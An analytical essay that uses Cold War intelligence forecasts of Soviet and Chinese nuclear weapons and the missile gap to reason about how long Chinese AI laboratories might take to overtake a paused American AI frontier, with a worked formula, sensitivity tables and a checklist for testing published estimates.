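Several scientists gave shorter estimates, partly because they had met Soviet physicists before the war and respected them. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years to build a bomb. Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five. But access to secret information did not make people more accurate. Arthur Compton, who had directed one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, said in 1948 that the Soviets needed at least four more years and that he wouldn't be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970.

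US intelligence analysts' forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb, which was tested in August 1949, became less accurate as they did more work. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their estimates from October 1946, when they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they were almost certain it could not come before 1951. In July 1948 Truman received the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable.

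Analysts from several agencies kept both dates in July 1949. According to a State Department cover note, they had assumed the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly, because military planners wanted to be safe. Their estimate was meant to err on the early side, but it was still too late. On 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet test, CIA analysts who had lost touch with the agency's scientific work repeated the mid-1953 date (Burr, 2009). By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from the explosion.

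The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, later told Congress that the error was only "a few months". He was counting from the forecast's earliest possible date, which was off by about ten months. Its most probable date was off by almost four years.

#### Uranium and export controls

The analysts gave too much weight to a Soviet shortage of uranium. An Anglo-American trust under Groves controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, and Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing it. The analysts believed these measures were working and offset whatever the Soviets gained from captured German scientists or spying.

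A worst-case forecast made in June 1947 put the first Soviet bomb no earlier than January 1950. The forecasters thought the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had taken 31 months to get from that reactor to a bomb, so the Soviets would need until January 1950 even if they moved as fast. The Soviets tested a bomb five months before that date.

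The analysts had good evidence that their uranium figures were wrong. A chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of exceptionally pure calcium a month, while the United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside a nuclear programme, and the quantity was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that this pointed to two large reactors, but they trusted pre-war geological surveys that showed too little ore to supply them. The Soviets had been mining deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about.

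People who count Chinese AI chips could make the same mistake. If the count implies that Chinese models should be much further behind than they are, the count is probably too low or the models need less compute than the forecaster assumed. The restrictions on uranium did slow the Soviets, as Gordin notes, but by less than the analysts expected.

#### Spying, knowledge and priority

Spies in the Manhattan Project saved the Soviets a year or two, according to Burr. Without that help, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still well before mid-1953, so spying explains about a quarter to half of the error. The CIA believed until at least 1950 that the Soviets had gained nothing from the spies.

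The Soviets also knew that a bomb would work, which Steury calls an "incalculable" advantage. The Americans had started without knowing this. After the war, they also published an official account of how they built the bomb. In his October forecast, Groves assumed a rival with no particular ideas, which did not describe the Soviet Union.

Groves was right that industry and uranium would be the main obstacles. Gordin thinks he failed to allow for Joseph Stalin, who could force the whole economy to serve the project and take factories from Eastern Europe. The CIA's 1948 memo reported that the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which was a sign of trouble but also of how much Stalin cared. Analysts credited the programme's "top priority" only after the test, in the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949).

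A much simpler forecast would have done better than any of these. The Manhattan Project took three and a half years, so anyone who assumed in August 1945 that the Soviets would work at the same speed would have predicted a bomb in early 1949, about six months too soon. This forecast uses the earlier formula for catch-up time, with the follower's speed set equal to the leader's. It came close because the Soviets' advantages and disadvantages roughly cancelled out, which nobody could have known beforehand. Gordin adds that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, so copying the leader's work and knowing a bomb was possible have not made any follower faster than the leader.

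### The Chinese bomb

China's nuclear programme depended on Soviet help until about 1960, when the two countries fell out and the Soviet technicians left. American analysts considered the effect in *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) and thought that China could test a bomb in early 1963 if everything went well, but that the test would probably come after 1963, and perhaps several years later. The Air Force disagreed later that year and expected a test in 1963 or 1964.

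Aerial photographs then revealed what looked like a reactor for making plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel an atomic bomb. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) concluded that China could test a bomb made with this plutonium in early 1964 at the earliest, or in late 1964 or 1965 if it had the normal amount of trouble.

By August 1964, new photographs showed a test site at Lop Nur that could be ready in about two months. But the analysts believed the reactor had started only in late 1963 or early 1964. They thought making enough plutonium and building a device would take at least 18 months from then, so the device would not be ready before mid-1965. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) called it "incongruous" to finish a test site with nothing to test, but attributed the mismatch to the site's remoteness and the often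 uneven progress of Chinese weapons projects. On balance, the analysts expected the test after the end of 1964.

China tested its bomb on 16 October, 51 days later. The bomb used enriched uranium rather than plutonium, so the date of the first plutonium was irrelevant. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts knew about. In 1963 they had judged that its main building needed at least twice the floor area to make weapon-grade uranium. They did not expect the plant to make any before 1966 and thought 1968 or 1969 more likely. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) dates the start of that production to late 1963 and notes that Washington expected plutonium partly because earlier nuclear powers had started with it.

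Some officials did better by paying attention to the test site. In September the Soviet ambassador told the Americans that China could test at almost any time, and on 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that an explosion might come soon. The CIA withdrew its August judgement on 15 October, the day before the test, when Chamberlain (1964) predicted in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that China would test within six to eight months.

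The August estimate was still better than the 1949 forecast. It said that the evidence did not allow much confidence and that a test before the end of the year was possible. In 1949 the test came before the earliest date the analysts had thought even remotely possible.

#### Losing outside help

The Lanzhou plant is the most useful part of the Chinese case for forecasting what would happen if Chinese laboratories could no longer learn from American models. The analysts believed that the Soviet withdrawal had "greatly retarded" China's programme. They knew the Soviets could not undo the work already finished, including much of the plant, but they badly underestimated how quickly China could complete the rest alone. Chinese laboratories would likewise keep the models, data and methods they already had. The withdrawal surely delayed China, though nobody can say how much sooner it would have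 had a bomb with continued Soviet help.

China then developed a hydrogen bomb much faster than expected. In 1962 analysts thought China was unlikely to develop one during the 1960s. After its first atomic test, they still considered a deliverable hydrogen bomb unlikely "for several years", according to the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965). China exploded one in June 1967, 32 months after that test. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years.

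### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and put the first satellite into orbit. Many Americans began to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. One *National Intelligence Estimate*, a formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Air Force intelligence expected a number near the top of that range.

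The Soviets deployed only four of their first ICBM, the R-7, according to Weapons and Warfare. It was an impractical weapon, and a better missile was already in development. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later admitted that the R-7 had been only a "symbolic counterthreat".

The American forecasters were roughly right about when the first Soviet missiles would enter service. A history by the CIA (1975) calls their late-1959 forecast realistic and traces the dispute to how many missiles the Soviets meant to build and how fast. Analysts could not settle that from photographs of factories and test ranges. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the ICBM force more accurately because they started from different assumptions.

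In another *National Intelligence Estimate*, analysts called their later figures "highly tentative", partly because Soviet plans would depend on what forces the Americans built, and they gave no figures beyond 1963.

Analysts eventually corrected the forecasts using satellite photographs. In a further *National Intelligence Estimate*, they reported that by the summer of 1961 they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found none at many suspected sites. In September they cut their figure to no more than 25, according to Military Wiki. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), saying that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have about 250 by mid-1963. In October 1963 US intelligence counted between 105 and 120 in operation.

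### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, November 1945 | Soviet bomb in 15–20 years | August 1949 | 11–16 years too late |
| Szilard, October 1945 | Soviet bomb in six years | August 1949 | About two years too late |
| US intelligence, October 1946 | Soviet bomb in 1950–1953 | August 1949 | Four months to four years too late |
| US intelligence, 1948 and 1949 | Soviet bomb most likely in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Almost four years too late |
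| US Air Force, December 1962 | Chinese test in 1963 or 1964 | October 1964 | None |
| US intelligence, July 1963 | Chinese test in late 1964 or 1965, with normal trouble | October 1964 | Right date, wrong material |
| US intelligence, August 1964 | Chinese test after 1964 | October 1964 | At least two and a half months too late |
| US intelligence, April 1962 | No Chinese hydrogen bomb in the 1960s | June 1967 | At least two and a half years too late |
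| US intelligence, around 1960 | 140–200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 | Four | 35–50 times too many |
| US Air Force, September 1961 | About 250 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 | 105–120 in October 1963 | More than twice too many |

These cases cannot show how often such forecasts fail. Historians write more about surprises than about estimates that came true, so the table probably makes forecasters look less accurate than they were.

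It also shows why a forecaster's interests are a poor basis for correcting a forecast. Gordin says the Air Force favoured early dates for a Soviet bomb because it would carry America's own nuclear weapons, while the Navy favoured late ones. The Air Force again expected fast progress from China and from Soviet missile builders, but was right only about China.

### Mistakes that could recur with AI

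American analysts twice assumed that a rival would follow the route others had taken. In 1945, at least, the leader's speed was a better guide to when the rival would catch up than the leader's route was. Someone who estimates China's catch-up time from the compute an American laboratory used could make the same mistake, since DeepSeek may have needed only a tenth as much for R1 as OpenAI did for o1.

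They also missed how much a rival's priorities could change. Groves did not foresee that Hiroshima would make the bomb urgent for Stalin. An American AI pause might likewise persuade Beijing that the lead had come within reach, and a forecaster who treats China's present preference for deploying AI as fixed would miss that change.

Forecasters of the missile gap assumed that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. Calculations based on chips and algorithmic progress have a similar weakness, because they estimate when a Chinese laboratory could pass a paused frontier rather than when it would. The risk of error is greatest when forecasting a large lead. The missile forecasters correctly predicted when deployment would begin but greatly overestimated its scale, and a forecaster could similarly be right about when China first moves ahead but wrong about how far ahead it gets.

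Forecasters tend to overcorrect after a surprise. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, Air Force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. Burr notes that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The test had shown that they could make one bomb, but it was little evidence of how quickly they could make 50. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the later overestimates of Soviet missiles partly to the impression made by Soviet rockets and satellites from 1957 onwards. The reaction to DeepSeek R1 was a similar overcorrection.

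A subtler error is to repeat a number after its meaning has changed. People who said in 1945 that the Soviets were five years from a bomb often said five years again in 1947 and 1949. Some meant a first test and others a usable stockpile, so they agreed less than they seemed to. "Six months behind" could mislead in the same way if people take a measured lag to be the time left until the follower catches up.

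### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A first atomic bomb is a clear target because a test shows whether it works. The Soviets and the Chinese were also trying to match something they knew could be built. Their record is therefore evidence about how fast a follower moves before it catches up, but it is little help in estimating how fast a Chinese laboratory would advance after passing a paused American frontier.

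AI forecasters have much better information than the CIA had. American analysts had no agents on Soviet territory and saw no finished product until the 1949 test, whereas anyone can test a new Chinese model within days of its release. Because releases are frequent, forecasters should learn within months if a forecast was wrong. This advantage would shrink if Chinese laboratories kept their best models internal during a pause. Forecasters would then have to rely on indirect evidence such as chip purchases and construction, much as the CIA relied on calcium shipments.

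Borrowing is also easier in AI. Stalin needed spies inside the Manhattan Project, while a Chinese lab can send questions to an American model or download an open one. The year or two that spying saved the Soviets is therefore a poor guide to how much time a follower would save by borrowing now.

Finally, the leaders in these cases never paused. The United States kept building bombs and missiles throughout. This didn't change what the Soviets had to do to build a first bomb, so their target was as fixed as a paused AI frontier would be. But it did affect how much rivals wanted the bomb. In 1956, after several confrontations with the United States, Mao Zedong told his colleagues that China needed the bomb if it did not want to be bullied. An American AI pause might make Chinese leaders feel less threatened, or they might see it as an opportunity, and none of these cases shows which is more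 likely.

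## A worked forecast and what drives its spread

A forecaster can combine the estimates of lag, borrowing, chips and motivation in one short calculation by using the same unit for all of them. The unit is a month of past frontier progress, which is the American frontier's average monthly gain before the pause, or about 1.2 points on the ECI. The follower's distance is the number of these months by which it trails the frontier, and its speed is the number it covers in a calendar month. Every result here is an illustration, because nobody has measured how fast a Chinese laboratory would move after the Americans paused.

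With an extra term for waiting, the two-stage formula becomes

time to overtake = D / c + W + M / s

W is the time the follower waits at parity before trying to lead. As before, D is the distance to the frozen frontier, M is the margin, and c and s are the speeds before and after parity.

### The starting case

The starting distance is seven months, Epoch AI's average lag for 2023 to 2025. Barry's newer figure for cybersecurity is similar, at six to seven months. Chinese laboratories have been gaining 12 to 16 ECI points a year, depending on the trend line, and the US frontier has been gaining 14. That puts the follower's speed between 0.9 and 1.2 times the US pace, so 1 is a reasonable starting value. At that speed, the follower reaches parity with the best released American model in seven months. If the target is the best internal model, ChinaTalk's allowance of two months raises both the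 distance and the time to parity to nine months.

The starting distance could be wrong by several months even before counting internal models. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Seven months falls between the two ranges.

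After a large jump by the leader, the lag understates how far behind the follower is. In late 2026, for example, 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some more months to match Mythos Preview, so a forecast of parity seven months after its April announcement would probably have been too early. In such cases, dividing the gap in points by the leader's past monthly gain is better. By this method, the 7.7 points between Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra come to 6.6 months.

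### Without borrowing

If all borrowing ended on the day of the stop, the forecast would start from ChinaTalk's estimate that an unaided China would trail by 13 to 14 months. Adding two months to the upper end for internal models gives a range of 13 to 16 months.

However, the 13 months may already include those two. IFP derives the 13 months from the American advantage in compute, which determines what a laboratory can build, whether or not it releases the result. On that reasoning, the 13 months already cover internal models, and adding two more would be double-counting. But IFP's final figure of 6.5 months, after distillation, matches the lag behind released models. This suggests that the 13 months refer to released models too, in which case a forecaster should add the two. The evidence doesn't settle this, so it is better to keep the whole range.

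A forecaster can count something twice in two other ways. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so if they hold theirs for a month on average, the allowance should be one month instead of two. If the nine months instead come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, they already allow for chip restrictions and the distillation crackdown, so lowering the follower's speed because of those restrictions would count them twice.

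The shorter range of seven to nine months is better if the frozen model stays on sale. The follower would keep what it had already borrowed and could go on learning from the American model until it caught up, even though that model was no longer improving. American laboratories normally replace their best model within months, but during a pause a follower could query the same one for as long as it liked.

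American defences would make this harder but would not end it. In July, Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese firms that distil covertly on an industrial scale, or to add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials made no concrete commitments when American officials raised the matter in Chengdu that month, and that Beijing encourages distillation because it makes AI cheaper for factories.

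Training on the outputs of a model that US companies sell doesn't help the follower match a model they keep internal. If the follower covers the first seven months of the gap at full speed and the last two at half speed, it needs 7 + 2 / 0.5, or 11 months, to match the best internal model.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The table starts from a distance of seven months and a speed of 1, then changes one assumption in each row. The third column requires a lead equal to three months of past progress. The rows run from the largest effect on that column to the smallest.

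| Change to the starting case | Months to parity | Months to a three-month lead | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | – |
| The follower waits a year at parity | 7 | 22 | +12 |
| Thieves take the frozen model on the first day | 0 | 3 | −7 |
| Borrowing ends at the stop | 13–14 | 16–17 | +6 to +7 |
| Chip supply halves (speed 0.7) | 10 | 14.3 | +4.3 |
| AI speeds up research (speed 1.5) | 4.7 | 6.7 | −3.3 |
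| The starting lag is four months or ten | 4 or 10 | 7 or 13 | −3 or +3 |
| Speed halves after parity | 7 | 13 | +3 |
| The target is the best internal model | 9 | 12 | +2 |

**The margin.** Three months of progress is 3.5 ECI points. Epoch AI scores Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9, with an interval from 146.7 to 152.5, so a one-point lead over it could easily be measurement error. A 3.5-point lead would be outside that interval, but the same lead over GPT-5.2 would be within that model's interval, which extends five points above its score.

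**Chips.** Parrack's figures imply a speed of 0.7 for a laboratory that loses half its research compute. Heim points out that export controls affect a whole industry more than individual training runs, so the loss could be smaller for a single flagship model. But the next step up may need much more compute than the last. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has ten trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and says that several other American laboratories are working on models of that size.

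**Automated research.** There are early signs that Chinese models can help to build their successors. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, according to CNAS. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. As scaling01 explains, this skill matters for research because every new design needs a series of experiments, and better programs let a laboratory run them faster and more cheaply. This evidence doesn't show that research would speed up by half, so the 1.5 is only a test value.

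The one-year wait is arbitrary. If Chan is right about Beijing's priorities, or if Chinese leaders are following the ten-year plan described in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the wait could be far longer than any pause.

**Theft.** Parrack warns that theft could erase much or all of the American lead "overnight", and the table assumes that it does. Theft brings the follower level but not ahead, because the follower still has to improve the stolen model. Epoch AI allows three months for a new training run, which happens to match the three months in the table. Theft also matters less the later it comes. A theft in month five would bring parity forward by two months, and after parity the follower would gain nothing by stealing the same model.

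### Which assumptions matter most

The ranking of assumptions depends on which event the forecaster wants to date. For parity, theft and the end of borrowing matter most, and each moves the date by six or seven months. The chip supply and the starting lag each move it by three months. The follower's willingness to lead has no effect on the date of parity, but it matters most for the date of a three-month lead.

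The order also depends on the size of each change. A three-month wait would move the date of the lead less than halving the chip supply would. The safest conclusion is that the most common disputes, about whether China is six or eight months behind and whether to count internal models, are among the less important. Changes in borrowing and the follower's decision at parity can each move the date more, although there is far less evidence about either.

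An assumption can greatly change the chance of an early Chinese lead while barely changing a forecaster's median. Suppose a forecaster gives theft on the first day a 10 per cent chance and otherwise expects a Chinese lead after about ten months. The median hardly moves, because the forecast is unchanged in nine cases out of ten. But the chance of a Chinese lead within three months rises from almost nothing to 10 per cent, which a government planning a pause would want to know.

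The effects also compound. From a baseline of parity at seven months, an internal target alone adds two months and a speed of 0.7 alone adds three. Together they move parity to 9 / 0.7, or almost 13 months, rather than 12, because the slower follower also takes longer to cover the extra distance. The difference grows when more things go wrong for the follower at once.

### When overtaking takes years, or never happens

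Several plausible combinations put overtaking two and a half to more than three years away:

| Case | Calculation | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking means a 12-month lead, and speed halves after parity | 7 + 12 / 0.5 | 31 |
| The target is internal, borrowing ends and chip supply halves | (9 + 3) / 0.35 | 34 |
| The Americans slow to half speed instead of stopping, and chip supply halves | 7 / (0.7 − 0.5) | 35 |
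| The Americans stop with a 24-month lead, and chip supply halves | (24 + 3) / 0.7 | 39 |

In the second row, the speed of 0.35 is the speed of a follower without help, half the old American speed, multiplied by 0.7 for the lost chips. The third row gives the time to catch up with a frontier that is still moving. The fourth uses the upper end of Anthropic's range for 2028, which a forecaster should treat as a hope rather than a prediction.

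The follower might also never overtake, most simply because the Americans resumed first. In the starting case, a six-month pause ends with China one month short of parity, and the race continues with a much smaller American lead. If the Americans only slowed to 0.7, a follower also at 0.7 would never catch up.

China could also reach parity and stay there, either because its leaders were content or because its laboratories could not advance alone. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese laboratories had distilled Claude, instead of building independent infrastructure, "just to be fast". Such a laboratory's speed, s, might be low for some time after the model it distilled stopped improving. Even at a speed of 0.1, China would need 30 months, longer than most proposed pauses, to turn parity into a three-month lead. But Chinese laboratories have also made inventions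 of their own, so a speed that low is unlikely for the country as a whole.

### Checking somebody else's figure

These questions will expose most of the problems in a published estimate:

1. What do the Americans do in the forecast? If they keep going, the number is a lag or a forecast about a race, and it does not apply to a pause.
2. Which model does the follower have to match, and can it still query that model?
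3. What speed does the forecast imply? To find it, divide the distance by the number of months forecast.
4. Has the forecaster counted internal models, chip restrictions or lost borrowing twice?
5. Does the forecast end at parity or at a lead, and how large a lead?
6. How likely does the forecaster think theft is, and how likely is it that the follower never tries to lead?
7. Which assumption would change the answer most, and what evidence supports it?

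The third question is often the most useful. After Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Elon Musk wrote that he expected China to match the current frontier by early 2027, seven to nine months later. Zhipu's Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long". The Hindustan Times put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on public tests, so Musk's forecast implies a speed of about 0.5. But if GLM-5.2 was eight to ten months behind, as Tveit Ihle had found for earlier Chinese models on private tests, the same forecast implies a speed of between 0.9 and 1.4. Musk and Tang might have disagreed about how fast Chinese laboratories move, or only about how far they still had to go.
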